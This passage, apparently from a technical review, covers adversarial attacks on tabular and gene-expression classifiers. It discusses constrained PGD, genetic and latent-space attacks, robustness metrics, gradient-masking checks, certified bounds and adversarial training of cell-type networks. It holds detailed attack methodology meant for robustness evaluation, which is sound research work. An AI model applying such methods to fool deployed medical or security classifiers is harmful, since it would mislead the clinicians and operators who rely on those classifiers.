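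The loan table had 47 features and ten rules linking them. Simonetto and colleagues used C-PGD to try to get 4,000 records of bad loans classified as good ones. It produced a valid record for 61.7% of them and a misclassified record for 22.0%, but a record that was both for only 9.85%. Doubling the iterations from 1,000 to 2,000 raised this to 10.75%. On the botnet table, which had 360 rules linking its features, C-PGD never succeeded. The researchers attribute this to the large number of penalties, whose gradients point in different directions.

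Valid adversarial examples did exist, although testing with C-PGD alone would have made the botnet network seem perfectly robust. A second attack in the same study, MoEvA2, succeeded on 97.48% of the loan records and 100% of the botnet records with the same rules and budgets. MoEvA2 is a genetic algorithm that starts with many copies of the original record, which satisfies all the rules, then repeatedly combines and mutates them. It keeps the copies that best fool the network, stay close to the original and satisfy the rules. It needs only the model's output, so it can also attack models that have no gradient.

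### The adaptive version

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* describes an improved version called CAPGD, which takes its adaptive step size and momentum from Auto-PGD. CAPGD runs twice, once from the original record and once from a random point. After every step, it repairs any feature that the rules define in terms of others. In an expression table, the cell's total count would be such a feature.

The study covered 20 combinations of four tabular datasets and five network designs, with ten iterations per gradient attack and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The table gives robust accuracy, in per cent, for four of these combinations. MOEVA is a slightly different name for the genetic attack.

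| Table and network | No attack | C-PGD | CAPGD | MOEVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites, TabTransformer | 93.6 | 91.9 | 10.9 | 18.2 |
| Loans, RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Intensive-care survival, TabNet | 79.7 | 76.0 | 10.2 | 13.9 |
| Botnet traffic, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 |

CAPGD was far stronger than C-PGD on three of the tabular datasets, but the comparison may overstate its advantage. C-PGD's step size starts at ε/10 and, under the published formula, shrinks tenfold with each iteration in a ten-iteration run. The steps add up to only about ε/9, so C-PGD could not have explored most of its perturbation budget.

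Removing CAPGD's adaptive step size weakened the attack, raising robust accuracy on the intensive-care TabNet from 10.2% to 42.3%. Removing only the repair after each step raised robust accuracy from 6.3% to 30.4% on the loan TabNet but hardly changed it on the phishing and intensive-care datasets, so repair during the search matters for some sets of rules and not for others.

On the botnet data, CAPGD did not change the accuracy of any of the five networks. The genetic search reduced TabNet's accuracy to 0.0% and VIME's from 95.1% to 40.8%. The study counts an invalid record as correctly classified, so an accuracy of 96.1% can mean that the attack never produced a valid record. The study recommends running CAPGD first, then the genetic search on the records where CAPGD failed. This combination gave the lowest robust accuracy, or tied for it, in 19 of the 20 cases and was up to five times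 faster than the genetic search alone.

None of these tables held expression data. The largest table used to test either gradient attack had 756 features, and the rules came from banking, web addresses, network traffic and hospital records. Expression data have fewer kinds of rule but many more features, so it is hard to guess whether CAPGD would work as well on them as it did on loan data or as poorly as it did on botnet traffic.

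### Moving through a generative model

Nobody can write down all the correlations among thousands of genes as rules, but a generative model can learn some of them from data. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has two parts. An encoder compresses a profile into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and a decoder rebuilds the profile from the code. An attack can perturb the code z in place of the profile:

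altered profile = decoder(z + δ)

The gradient passes back through the classifier and then through the decoder to the code. Because the decoder has learned to produce realistic profiles, most small changes to the code should give plausible ones.

He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, tested this on six tables, none of them expression data, using codes of 8 or 16 numbers. Their attack minimises the squared length of δ plus a term that disappears once a wrong class has the highest logit. They also measured how many altered rows were statistical outliers, and multiplied the success rate by the share of rows that were not. The table shows three of the results for an MLP, in per cent:

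| Table | Attack | Success rate | Outliers | Success within distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | PGD | 96.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Phishing websites | Latent | 98.0 | 17.8 | 80.6 |
| Census income | PGD | 95.8 | 78.2 | 20.8 |
| Census income | Latent | 51.0 | 16.5 | 42.6 |
| German credit | PGD | 89.5 | 21.3 | 70.4 |
| German credit | Latent | 9.4 | 0.0 | 9.4 |

The German credit table has only 1,000 rows, too few for the VAE to reconstruct them well, and no latent attack exceeded 18.1% on any network trained on it. This suggests that latent attacks may also do poorly on expression data such as the TCGA table, which has more samples (9,680) but far more features (16,335 genes, compared with 19 features in the credit table). Large single-cell datasets are more promising.

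The outlier test slightly favours the latent attack because it measures distance in the latent space of the same VAE that the attack uses. The success rate can also include errors that the attack did not cause, since a decoder never rebuilds a profile exactly. To measure these errors, an analyst should first pass the unaltered profiles through the VAE and count how many predictions change.

A more basic problem is that the limit on δ applies to the latent code rather than the expression profile. A small change in the code may change gene expression a lot and produce a realistic profile of another cell type. If a T-cell profile becomes a convincing B-cell profile and the classifier labels it "B cell", the classifier is correct. Latent attacks therefore still need a limit on how much the profile itself changes and a check that the original label still applies.

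### A generator for changes of tissue

The best-known study of this kind on expression data has the same problem. In *Cellular State Transformations Using Deep Learning for Precision Medicine Applications*, Targonski, Bender and colleagues (2020) built the Transcriptome State Perturbation Generator (TSPG), a neural network that takes a profile as input and produces a perturbation in a single pass, without PGD's iterations. They used bulk RNA-sequencing profiles scaled from 0 to 1. The generator can change any gene's value by up to 1 in either direction, enough to silence the gene or switch it fully on, and the method then clips the result to between 0 and 1.

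Four terms make up the generator's loss:

- A discriminator term, which rewards profiles that a second network cannot tell from real ones.
- A classification term, which rewards profiles that the target classifier assigns to the chosen tissue.
- The ℓ2 norm of the perturbation, which discourages large changes.
- The ℓ1 distance between the altered profile and a random profile, drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the chosen tissue.

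The researchers added the last term to AdvGAN, an image attack. They report that it made the results significantly more plausible biologically, but they give no figure for the improvement.

The researchers trained generators on profiles of healthy tissue from 53 parts of the body, using sets of 36 to 4,386 genes. For six combinations of gene set and target tissue, the classifier assigned between 99.8% and 100% of altered profiles to the target. They call this "quite trivial" and suggest that the classifier was simple and had no defence. These rates cover every profile in the dataset, including those the generator had trained on.

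The figure is a very poor measure of vulnerability because the loss pulls each profile towards real profiles of the target tissue, and the researchers did not require the changes to be small. A brain profile that now has the expression pattern of heart muscle arguably should receive the label "heart".

When the generator altered profiles from 53 source tissues to resemble heart muscle, the 20 genes it raised most in each tissue came to only 85 different genes, many with roles in muscle. The lowered genes were more varied, with 642 in all, because they depended more on the source tissue. The researchers also moved the profile of one patient's kidney tumour towards normal tissue. Of the 418 genes that the generator raised most, a standard statistical comparison of many patients found that 85% were also lower in tumours. Only 34% of the 444 genes it lowered most were higher in tumours. The researchers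 attribute the mismatches to features of the individual tumour, but errors by the generator could also produce them.

### Measuring how far an attack strays

He and colleagues proposed four numerical measures of how conspicuous an altered row is:

- **Proximity** is the distance from the original, usually in the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm.
- **Sparsity** is the number of features changed.
- **Deviation** is the Mahalanobis length of the perturbation, which is large when features move against their usual correlations.
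- **Sensitivity** is the sum of the changes in standard deviations, so it penalises changes to features that rarely vary.

Lower values are better on all four. The next table shows their results for an MLP on a breast-cancer dataset with 30 measurements per tumour. PGD had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool have no budget and search for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification.

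| Measure | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 96.9% | 82.8% | 96.9% |
| Proximity (ℓ2) | 1.47 | 0.28 | 1.54 |
| Sparsity | 29.9 | 29.8 | 29.8 |
| Deviation | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Sensitivity | 1.90 | 0.24 | 1.66 |

All three attacks changed nearly every measurement, but PGD moved profiles about five times as far as Carlini-Wagner did, partly because basic PGD keeps using its perturbation budget after it has succeeded. He et al. conclude that PGD consistently strays further from the data distribution than attacks that minimise the perturbation. In their own results, however, DeepFool, which is one of those attacks, had a higher deviation than PGD in 7 of 15 comparisons.

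*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same measures to 11 tables and four kinds of model. On tables with only numerical features, PGD usually changed 80 to 100% of the features. Its outlier rate was at or near 100% on the census table, compared with 14 to 34% for Carlini-Wagner. But some of the benchmark's distances can't be right for the stated budget. With five features and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the largest possible ℓ2 distance is 0.3 × √5 = 0.67, but the benchmark reports 1.27 for PGD on such a table. Either the budget was larger or the projection was not working. Comparing the ℓ2 distance with ε√d, where ε is the ℓ∞ budget and d is the number of features, quickly catches this kind of mistake in any PGD run.

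Outlier rates also depend heavily on how a study computes them. On the same table of electricity prices, PGD had a rate of 0% in the latent-space study, while the sign-based attacks, including PGD, had rates between 60 and 88% in the benchmark. The two studies used different budgets and scaling, and one measured distance in latent space, the other in feature space.

For ℓ∞ PGD on standardised expression data, three of the four measures are nearly redundant. If the attack changes all d genes by the maximum ε, sparsity is d, proximity is ε√d and sensitivity is εd for any classifier. Only deviation is worth computing, because it depends on which genes moved together.

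### Realism against search strength

Constraints are well justified when a test concerns profiles that patients and sequencers could produce. Without them, an attack can succeed every time using only impossible records, as plain PGD did on the botnet table. Constraints are less justified in a security test, because someone who edits a file of standardised values can enter a negative count. Unless the software rejects that count, plain PGD is the more realistic test.

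Constraints also make adversarial examples harder to find, so a failed search doesn't prove that a model is robust. Simonetto and colleagues used extra constraints as a defence. They added yes-or-no features, each recording whether exactly one of two other features was above its average, and retrained the networks. The genetic attack had to keep these features consistent, and its success rate fell from 97.48% to 80.43% on loans and from 100% to 0% on botnet traffic. The experiment doesn't show whether the retrained networks had fewer valid adversarial examples or the search just became harder.

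Floors and masks carry little of this risk, because PGD can enforce them exactly by clipping. An analyst testing for technical error has no good reason to leave out the floor. Rules about whole numbers, totals and correlations may make the search less effective. Before using any of these rules, the analyst should check that the unaltered profiles obey it, since a rule that real samples break is wrong.

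It also helps to report three figures at each budget: the share of profiles for which the attack fooled the classifier, the share for which it produced a valid profile, and the share for which it did both. Suppose plain PGD leaves a robust accuracy of 10% and a constrained attack leaves 70%. If plain PGD has searched well, the true robust accuracy under the constraints lies between the two. To see how much of the gap comes from a weak search, one can run a gradient-free search under the same constraints on the profiles for which the constrained attack failed.

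## Turning attack results into a measure of vulnerability

When a test set is attacked, the result for each profile is whether the attack found an altered copy that the classifier gets wrong. Measuring vulnerability from these results requires deciding which profiles to test, what to divide the number of successes by, and how far to trust a failed search as evidence that no such copy exists.

### The procedure

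1. Before training, set aside every cell or sample from some of the donors.
2. Compute the gene list, means and standard deviations from the training donors only, then freeze them.
3. Record the classifier's accuracy on the unaltered test profiles (its clean accuracy).
4. Attack every correctly classified test profile at each chosen ε.
5. Store the outcome for each profile, along with its donor, true class and predicted class.

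Cells from one donor share a genome, a tissue sample and usually a sequencing run. If some are in the training set and others in the test set, the network can score well by recognising the donor, and the results will probably look better than they would for a new patient. ε is measured in standard deviations of the training data, so recomputing them on the test set would change the size of the attack.

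An analyst may, however, tune the attack's step size and number of restarts on the test profiles themselves, because any adversarial example is real regardless of how the analyst found it.

### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test cells correctly, and PGD at ε = 0.1 then flips 190 of those 950 to a wrong class.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
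| Clean accuracy | 950 / 1,000 | 95% |
| Robust accuracy | 760 / 1,000 | 76% |
| Success rate among correctly classified cells | 190 / 950 | 20% |
| Success rate with existing errors included | 240 / 1,000 | 24% |

Either of the last two figures can appear as the "attack success rate". Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, note that papers differ on whether the original input has to be classified correctly. The 20% figure is the better one to report, because the attack did not cause the other 50 errors. It also links the two accuracies:

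robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate)

Here, 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76.

The denominator of an attack's success rate can be hard to find. Pagonis, Plomaritis and colleagues (2026), in *From Classification to Clinical Trust*, used FGSM to attack a network that tells two types of brain tumour apart on MRI scans. At the largest of three budgets, the attack flipped 74.3% of predictions. The test set had 450 scans, but the counts in the results imply that this percentage refers to the 420 scans that the network classified correctly with more than 90% confidence. The network classified another 11 scans correctly with less confidence. Accuracy on all 450 scans under this attack was therefore between 24.0% and 26.4%, depending on how many of those 11 predictions the attack would have flipped.

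As with restarts, a profile that faces several attacks counts as robust only if all of them fail. Suppose one attack fools 150 of the 950 cells, another fools 140, and 100 of these cells are fooled by both. The stronger attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 80%. Together the attacks fool 190 cells, which lowers it to 76%. Carlini and colleagues recommend this per-example reporting partly because it prevents muddled conclusions in which one classifier is "more robust" against one attack and a second classifier is "more robust" against another.

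### The smallest successful budget

Robust accuracy depends on the ε that the analyst picked. To avoid this dependence, the analyst can use binary search to find the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds on each profile. If PGD succeeds at 1.4, the next attempt uses 0.7, and if that fails, the next uses 1.05. Seven halvings narrow the range from 1.4 to about 0.01.

The two measures contain the same information. If already misclassified profiles are given a smallest budget of zero, robust accuracy at any ε is the share of profiles whose smallest budget is larger than ε. The median smallest budget is therefore the ε at which robust accuracy falls to 50%. The median is a convenient summary because, unlike the mean, it can be computed when some profiles are still classified correctly at every budget tested.

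Binary search assumes that PGD never fails at a larger budget after succeeding at a smaller one, but in practice it sometimes does. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), a study of neural networks with quantum components, ran PGD separately at each budget and found that the loss it reached rose consistently in only 35 of 40 evaluations. Counting a success at one budget as a success at every larger budget fixes this, since a perturbation that fits a budget of 0.1 also fits one of 0.2. The study did this for its reported curve but also kept the uncorrected results, because a dip in them is a sign that the search is unreliable.

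### Results for each class

An overall success rate can hide a class on which the classifier almost always fails under attack. Suppose 40 of the 950 correctly classified cells belong to a rare type and PGD flips 38 of them. Those 38 cells add only 4 percentage points to the success rate, but the classifier is almost useless for that type under attack. Pagonis and colleagues found a large gap even with only two classes, both brain tumours. At the middle budget, FGSM flipped 33.9% of predictions for glioma and 83.4% for meningioma. The network had recognised meningiomas slightly more often than gliomas on clean data, so its clean results did not reveal this weakness.

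The per-class results should also show which labels the cells receive after the attack, since some misclassifications matter far more than others. Averaging robust accuracy over the classes, as Bontonou and colleagues did for clean accuracy, stops the most common classes from dominating the result.

### Sampling error and donors

If the 1,000 cells were independent, the standard error of a robust accuracy of 76% would be

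√(0.76 × 0.24 / 1,000) = 1.35 percentage points

and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 73% to 79%. But cells from one donor tend to survive or fail together. Suppose the cells come from ten donors, 100 from each, and the outcomes for two cells from one donor have a correlation of 0.1. The usual formula for clustered samples multiplies the variance by

1 + (100 − 1) × 0.1 = 10.9

The 1,000 cells then give about as much information as 92 independent cells, and the margin of error grows from 2.6 points to almost 9. Adding more donors would reduce it, but sequencing ten times as many cells from the same donors would barely help.

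A bootstrap can include this effect. The analyst draws ten donors at random with replacement, takes all of their cells, recomputes robust accuracy, and repeats this a thousand times or more. The spread of the resulting accuracies gives the interval. With only ten donors, the interval is rough, so it makes sense to list each donor's result as well. Pagonis and colleagues had one examination for each of 450 test patients, so ordinary resampling was enough, and it gave an interval of 93.8% to 97.6% for their clean accuracy of 96%.

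Bulk data usually avoid the problem of repeated donors but have fewer profiles. The smallest cancer type in the TCGA table has 36 samples. Holding out a fifth of them for testing gives about seven test samples, so flipping a single prediction changes that type's robust accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

### Comparing two classifiers

A lower attack success rate does not always mean a better classifier. Suppose classifier A has a clean accuracy of 95% and an attack success rate of 20%, while classifier B has 80% and 15%. B's success rate is lower partly because the rate excludes the harder profiles that B misclassified before the attack. Under attack, A still labels 76% of all profiles correctly, compared with 68% for B.

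The measured difference in robustness between two networks also depends on the attack budget, ε. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* compared two networks trained on adversarial examples of clothing photographs, one with ε = 0.1 and the other with ε = 0.2. Their robust accuracy was almost the same when tested at ε = 0.1, at 73.0% and 75.3%, but at ε = 0.2 the first network fell to 8.4% while the second was at 68.2%.

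When comparing two expression classifiers whose pipelines scale genes differently, the hardest part is probably giving ε the same meaning for both. The analyst can define the perturbation budget on log expression, before the two pipelines diverge, and treat each pipeline's scaling as part of its network. The budget should cover every gene that either classifier uses. The type of budget also has to match. Carlini and colleagues say that comparing a network built to resist ℓ∞ attacks with one built to resist ℓ0 attacks is not meaningful.

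Comparing the two classifiers requires equally thorough attacks, which may need different settings. The number of iterations before the first error is a poor substitute for robust accuracy because it depends on the step size α.

Both attacks should use the same test profiles, so that the analyst can count the profiles that only one classifier still labels correctly under attack and check whether the difference holds across donors. A difference between two trained networks may also be due to chance. In *When Normalization Selects the Sign*, one model had 30.0% accuracy under attack at a middle budget, and a version without one of its components had 22.5%. These were averages over ten random seeds, and the standard deviation between seeds was about 13 percentage points for each version. With one seed each, the order could easily have been reversed. Retraining each expression classifier five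 or ten times takes little compute because the networks are small.

### What a list of altered genes can show

Ranking genes by how much an ℓ∞ PGD attack changed them does not identify the classifier's weak points, because the attack's sign steps leave most of the standardised changes tied at the limit, ε. Converting the changes back to log expression breaks the ties in a misleading way. Each gene then moves by about ε·σ, where σ is its standard deviation, so the top of the list contains the most variable genes in the dataset, and two unrelated classifiers would give nearly the same list.

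The directions of the changes are more useful. If PGD lowers a gene in 290 of 300 T cells, the network consistently treats high expression of that gene as evidence for T cells. A gene that PGD raises in half the cells and lowers in the other half has no such consistent role.

To measure a gene's importance, the analyst can multiply its gradient entry by the change in its expression value at each iteration, then add up the products. If the steps are small, the totals for all genes sum to roughly the total change in the loss, so each gene's total is its share of that change. A more direct test is to return a group of genes to their original values and see whether the correct prediction returns. Attacks that change few genes give clearer lists of important genes. In the single-gene attacks of Fievet and colleagues, for example, a success proves that changing that one gene is enough to change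 the prediction.

Even a good ranking describes the classifier and not the disease, because correlated genes can stand in for one another.

### Gradient masking

A classifier can withstand PGD because no adversarial example exists within the budget, or because its gradients don't lead the attack to one that does. The second case is called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three causes. Gradients can be missing or wrong, for instance because a step such as rounding has no useful slope. They can be random because the classifier changes between calls, or become extremely small or large in a very deep computation. Of the nine published defences the paper examined, seven relied on such gradients. Its attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

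A network can look robust because its gradients are zero, even if nobody designed it that way. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested undefended networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. One of them, a ResNet-20, classified 99.98% of validation images correctly. On all 1,000 images chosen for the attack, every entry of its gradient was exactly zero at PGD's first step. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss left its accuracy at 100%, even when the attack could change each pixel to any value. With a loss based on the difference between the logits, the same attack budget reduced accuracy to 0%.

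The same can happen to a tumour-or-normal classifier with near-perfect accuracy, so an analyst who sees a robust accuracy of 100% should check the gradients first.

Another ballot network, a small convolutional one, had zero gradients on all 500 filled bubbles and on none of the 500 empty ones. Under the cross-entropy attack at the largest budget, its accuracy was exactly 50%, as expected if the attack changed the prediction for every empty bubble and no filled one.

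### Checks for a failed search

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking, and Carlini and colleagues add others. Most of these signs involve comparing PGD with something that should be weaker.

| Check | Result if PGD is working |
|---|---|
| Run FGSM | PGD fools at least as many profiles |
| Double the iterations | Robust accuracy barely changes, and does not rise |
| Increase ε | Robust accuracy never rises |
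| Use a very large ε | Robust accuracy falls to about zero |
| Run a black-box attack | It fools fewer profiles, and hardly any that PGD missed |
| Add random noise of equal size | It fools far fewer profiles, and none that PGD missed |

One of the ballot networks, a VGG-16, clearly failed the check that a larger budget should not raise accuracy. Under cross-entropy, its accuracy was 0% when pixels could change by a quarter of their range, but 45.3% when they could change by the whole range. At the larger budget, the attack missed successful changes that the smaller budget already allowed.

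**A very large budget.** Expression data allow an exact version of this test. For each profile, the analyst finds the nearest test profile that the classifier correctly gives a different label, and measures the largest difference between the two profiles in any one gene. Once ε exceeds that distance, the box contains a real profile with another label, so some change within the budget must alter the prediction. If PGD still fails, the search missed it. For the 1,200-gene table discussed earlier, ε = 5 or 6 is usually enough. This budget is far too large to measure vulnerability, since the true label may change as well, but it is still suitable for checking the attack.

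One option for a black-box attack is SPSA, which estimates the gradient by randomly nudging all the inputs up or down and comparing the resulting losses. It has less information than PGD, so it should do worse. In *When Normalization Selects the Sign*, PGD found the most damaging perturbation in 3,198 cases and SPSA in 2. If the black-box attack does better on many profiles, the analyst should look for what those profiles have in common.

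**Random noise.** A fair control moves each gene by exactly ε in a random direction, which gives the noise the same length as a full PGD perturbation. Drawing each change evenly from between −ε and ε would make the noise only about 58% as long. Pagonis and colleagues ran a control of this kind, with the size of their FGSM attack but a random direction. FGSM flipped 6.9%, 56.7% and 74.3% of the predictions at the three budgets. The noise flipped none at any of them. The network's errors therefore came from the direction of the change and not merely from its size. (If the noise was drawn once per scan, zero flips in 420 scans rules out a true rate above about 0.7%, at 95% confidence.)

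Such a result is reassuring about measurement error that varies independently from gene to gene, but less so about differences between laboratories, which shift many genes together. Random noise also cannot replace an attack. Carlini and colleagues point out that if one random change in a billion causes an error, a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding such a change.

Some studies make the checks a condition for publishing a result. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* would claim robustness for a configuration only if PGD passed four checks: it had to succeed at a very large budget, reach at least as high a loss as SPSA, beat a random perturbation, and do no worse as the budget grew. All 50 configurations passed, but the study checked only one preselected example in each. An expression study can check several hundred profiles.

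The checks are good at exposing a bad search, but passing them does not prove that the gradients are sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample to treating the five signs as a sufficient test. In their work on label smoothing, Naseer and colleagues studied two training methods whose models generally passed the same tests but still lost a good deal of accuracy to an attack guided by a second network.

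### Upper bounds and certified bounds

Even without gradient masking, robust accuracy under PGD is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. The smallest perturbation budget at which PGD succeeds is likewise an upper bound on the smallest at which any attack would succeed.

For the two-gene classifier from the section on how PGD works, the smallest ε at which the margin can reach zero is 0.60. PGD started from the original profile with α = ε/4 fails until ε passes 0.70, because its steps keep jumping over the narrow strip where the margin is lowest.

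Unlike an attack, a certificate proves that no perturbation within some budget changes the prediction. For the two-gene classifier, the margin starts at 1.4 and never changes faster than 2 per unit of x₁ and 1 per unit of x₂, so within a budget of ε it cannot fall by more than 3ε. The classifier is therefore safe up to ε = 1.4/3, or about 0.47. An analyst who did not know the true value of 0.60 could say that it lies between 0.47 and 0.70.

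A whole test set can be bracketed in the same way:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under PGD

If a method certifies 550 of the 1,000 cells and PGD leaves 760 correct, the true robust accuracy is between 55% and 76%. The other 210 cells are undecided, because PGD did not break them and the method did not certify them. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that a certificate is sound but not complete, so failing to certify an input does not show that it is vulnerable. For logistic regression with two classes, there is no gap between the two bounds, because the largest possible fall in the score is exactly ε‖w‖₁.

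Certificates have an advantage over attacks when the analyst cares about biologically possible profiles. A proof that covers every point in the box also covers the realistic profiles in it, whereas a successful attack may have found a profile that is biologically impossible.

Exact proofs quickly become too expensive as networks grow. Randomised smoothing avoids this by changing the classifier. It makes many copies of a profile, adds random noise to each, and returns the class that the network predicts most often. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved a tight ℓ2 guarantee for this procedure, which works with any network. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) gives the result as follows. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise. If the most common class has a probability of at least p_A and every other class at most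 p_B, the answer cannot change for any perturbation shorter than

R = (s/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve.

For a profile of 1,200 standardised genes with s = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, R is 1.16. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε has a length of up to ε√1,200, so this certificate covers ε up to 0.034, about the level of technical noise in strongly expressed genes. Covering ε = 0.2 at the same probabilities would require noise with a standard deviation of 3, three times each gene's natural variation. An ordinary network would probably classify such noisy profiles poorly. A network trained on noisy copies might classify them well, because independent noise partly averages out over so many genes, but this would need testing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that the guarantee applies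 to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and that the certified distances are typically conservative.

Certified results on expression data appear to be rare, and the clearest example is very small. In *FANNet*, Naseer, Minhas and colleagues (2019) studied a network that distinguishes two types of leukaemia. They reduced the inputs from 7,129 genes to five and trained the network on 38 samples. It classified 94% of the 34 test samples correctly. They then used a model checker, a program that searches all the states of a system for a violation of a rule, to look for input changes that would alter those correct answers. It found none when each input could change by up to 11% of its value. Some samples were misclassified at slightly larger changes, while others withstood changes of 50%.

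The result is stronger than anything PGD could give for those samples, but the search allowed only whole percentages, so an error could in principle lie between two of the combinations it tested. With 23 possible values per gene, five genes have about 6.4 million combinations. Each added gene multiplies that number by 23, so the method cannot simply be extended to a profile of 2,500 genes.

Like an attack result, a certificate of this kind applies only to the profiles tested. Carlini and colleagues stress this limit of such proofs, which means a laboratory would have to run the certification again for each new patient.

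## Attacks on cell-type classifiers, and retraining against them

The main study of PGD on cell-type classifiers is the 2023 paper by Sadria and colleagues. They attacked networks trained on simulated and real single-cell data, retrained some of them to resist the attacks, and tested whether retraining also made the networks better at identifying biologically important genes. The attacks seriously impaired the networks on every dataset. How well the retraining worked is less certain, because it is unclear from the paper whether the researchers ran new attacks against the retrained networks.

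### The simulated cells

The first dataset came from SERGIO, which simulates single-cell data from a network of genes that regulate one another. With simulated data, the researchers know each cell's true type and which genes matter. They generated 2,700 cells with 1,200 genes and nine cell types, then tuned the number of layers and units in an MLP, which reached 98.2% accuracy. With the study's usual split of 80% of cells for training and 20% for testing, that is about ten errors in 540 test cells.

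Next they made an altered copy of every cell, using FGSM and PGD at a range of budgets. Based on the accuracy and UMAP checks described earlier, they kept ε values from 1 to 1.2 for FGSM. Those budgets are large for a whole profile, and the researchers chose them partly for their effect on accuracy, so the fall in accuracy cannot be used as evidence that the classifier is fragile.

The lowest accuracy the researchers report is 30%, which is still better than the 11% expected from guessing among nine equally common types. The 30% figure must refer to altered cells alone, although the paper describes testing the original network on a combined set of 2,700 altered and 2,700 unaltered cells. A network that classifies 98.2% of the unaltered cells correctly would score at least 49% on the combined set.

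### Real cells

The study then moved to four real datasets, and not all of them had the same tests:

| Data | Cells | Cell types | Attacks | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated (SERGIO) | 2,700 | 9 | FGSM and PGD | Yes |
| Developing mouse hippocampus | 18,231 | 14 | FGSM and PGD | Yes |
| Embryonic mouse pancreas | 2,531 | 7 | FGSM and PGD | Yes |
| Mouse lung | 2,500 in the reference set | Not stated | FGSM | No |
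| Human brain (Allen Brain Map) | 15,603 | 75 | FGSM | No |

Before the attack, the network classified most cell types in the hippocampus data well but confused mature and immature granule cells, which are two stages of the same kind of neuron. (The paper calls them granulocytes, which are white blood cells.) PGD lowered the network's accuracy significantly, but the main text doesn't give the size of the drop or the ε used.

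The lung and brain tests used classification methods that other groups had published. For the lung data, the researchers replaced the random forest in SingleCellNet with a support vector machine, because FGSM requires a gradient. The modified classifier's precision and recall on an independent set of lung cells fell under attack. This result applies to the support vector machine, and the published random forest may behave differently.

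The Allen Brain Map test followed the original more closely. The researchers trained an MLP with the published architecture and settings on 13,944 genes, and it reached a high F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) for each of the 75 cell types. After FGSM, the score fell steeply for every type. The test set was a fifth of the cells, about 42 per type on average, so a fall across all 75 types is unlikely to be chance.

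This test used only FGSM, so it probably understates the network's weakness. But without the value of ε, a reader cannot tell whether the network failed after a small change or a large one.

### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss small on the training profiles as they are. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small on the worst altered version of each profile:

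minimise over θ the average of [ max L(x + δ, y; θ) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The inner maximum is the problem that PGD approximates. The outer minimum is ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues built their image defence on this formula, and in practice the two parts alternate:

1. Take a batch of training profiles.
2. Run PGD on each profile against the network's current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the altered profiles, keeping their original labels.
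4. Update the weights to reduce that loss.
5. Throw the altered profiles away and start again with the next batch.

The perturbations have to be recomputed at every update because each update changes the network's gradients. Perturbations that fooled the network before may no longer work, while others may have become effective. With ten PGD iterations, each update takes eleven gradient computations instead of one. The extra computation is substantial for a large image network but minor for an MLP with a few hundred thousand weights.

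A method that requires less computation generates the altered profiles only once. The analyst trains a network normally, attacks every training profile, adds the altered copies to the training set with their original labels, and trains a second network. Because the attack uses only the first network's weights, the second network learns to classify the first network's adversarial examples, which may or may not help it classify adversarial examples generated from its own weights.

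### The recovery to almost 100%

Retraining on the simulated cells raised accuracy on attacked cells from as low as 30% to almost 100%, with both FGSM and PGD. Sadria and colleagues also report significant improvements on the hippocampus and pancreas data.

They also tested rare cell types by repeating the procedure after removing 75 to 85% of the cells from three of the nine simulated types. Retraining again helped all nine. If each type started with 300 cells, the reduced types would have kept 45 to 75, including 9 to 15 test cells. Each test cell would then account for 7 to 11 percentage points of a rare type's accuracy, so the experiment could detect a large recovery but not a modest difference between rare and common types.

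The paper does not make clear which of the two training methods produced these figures. Its introduction describes adversarial training as adding new examples in each training loop, but its results describe a single set of 5,400 cells, half of them altered, which sounds like the method that takes less computation. The paper also does not state which network the researchers attacked to make the final test examples.

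The code is public in the first author's GitHub repository, MehrshadSD/Robustness-interpretability. The study took its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, where each attack is tied to one classifier. The line of code that generates the attacked test cells therefore shows whether the perturbations were computed from the old network's gradients or the new one's.

If the test perturbations follow the new network's gradients, the recovery is evidence of robustness, though, as with any PGD test, the search may have missed stronger perturbations. If they follow the old network's gradients, the test is a transfer attack. A high score then shows that the new network no longer makes the old network's mistakes, but it is only weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who has the new network. The fall to 30% is valid in either case, because that attack used the gradients of the network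 it fooled.

### How a retrained network can pass the wrong test

The difference can reach the maximum possible. Suppose a network distinguishes cell types A and B by adding up weak evidence from 1,200 standardised genes. Each gene has a sign, + if high expression counts as evidence for A and − if it counts as evidence for B. Let u be the average of the genes' values after each is multiplied by its sign. Suppose also that typical A cells have u = 0.1, typical B cells have u = −0.1, and the network outputs A whenever u is positive.

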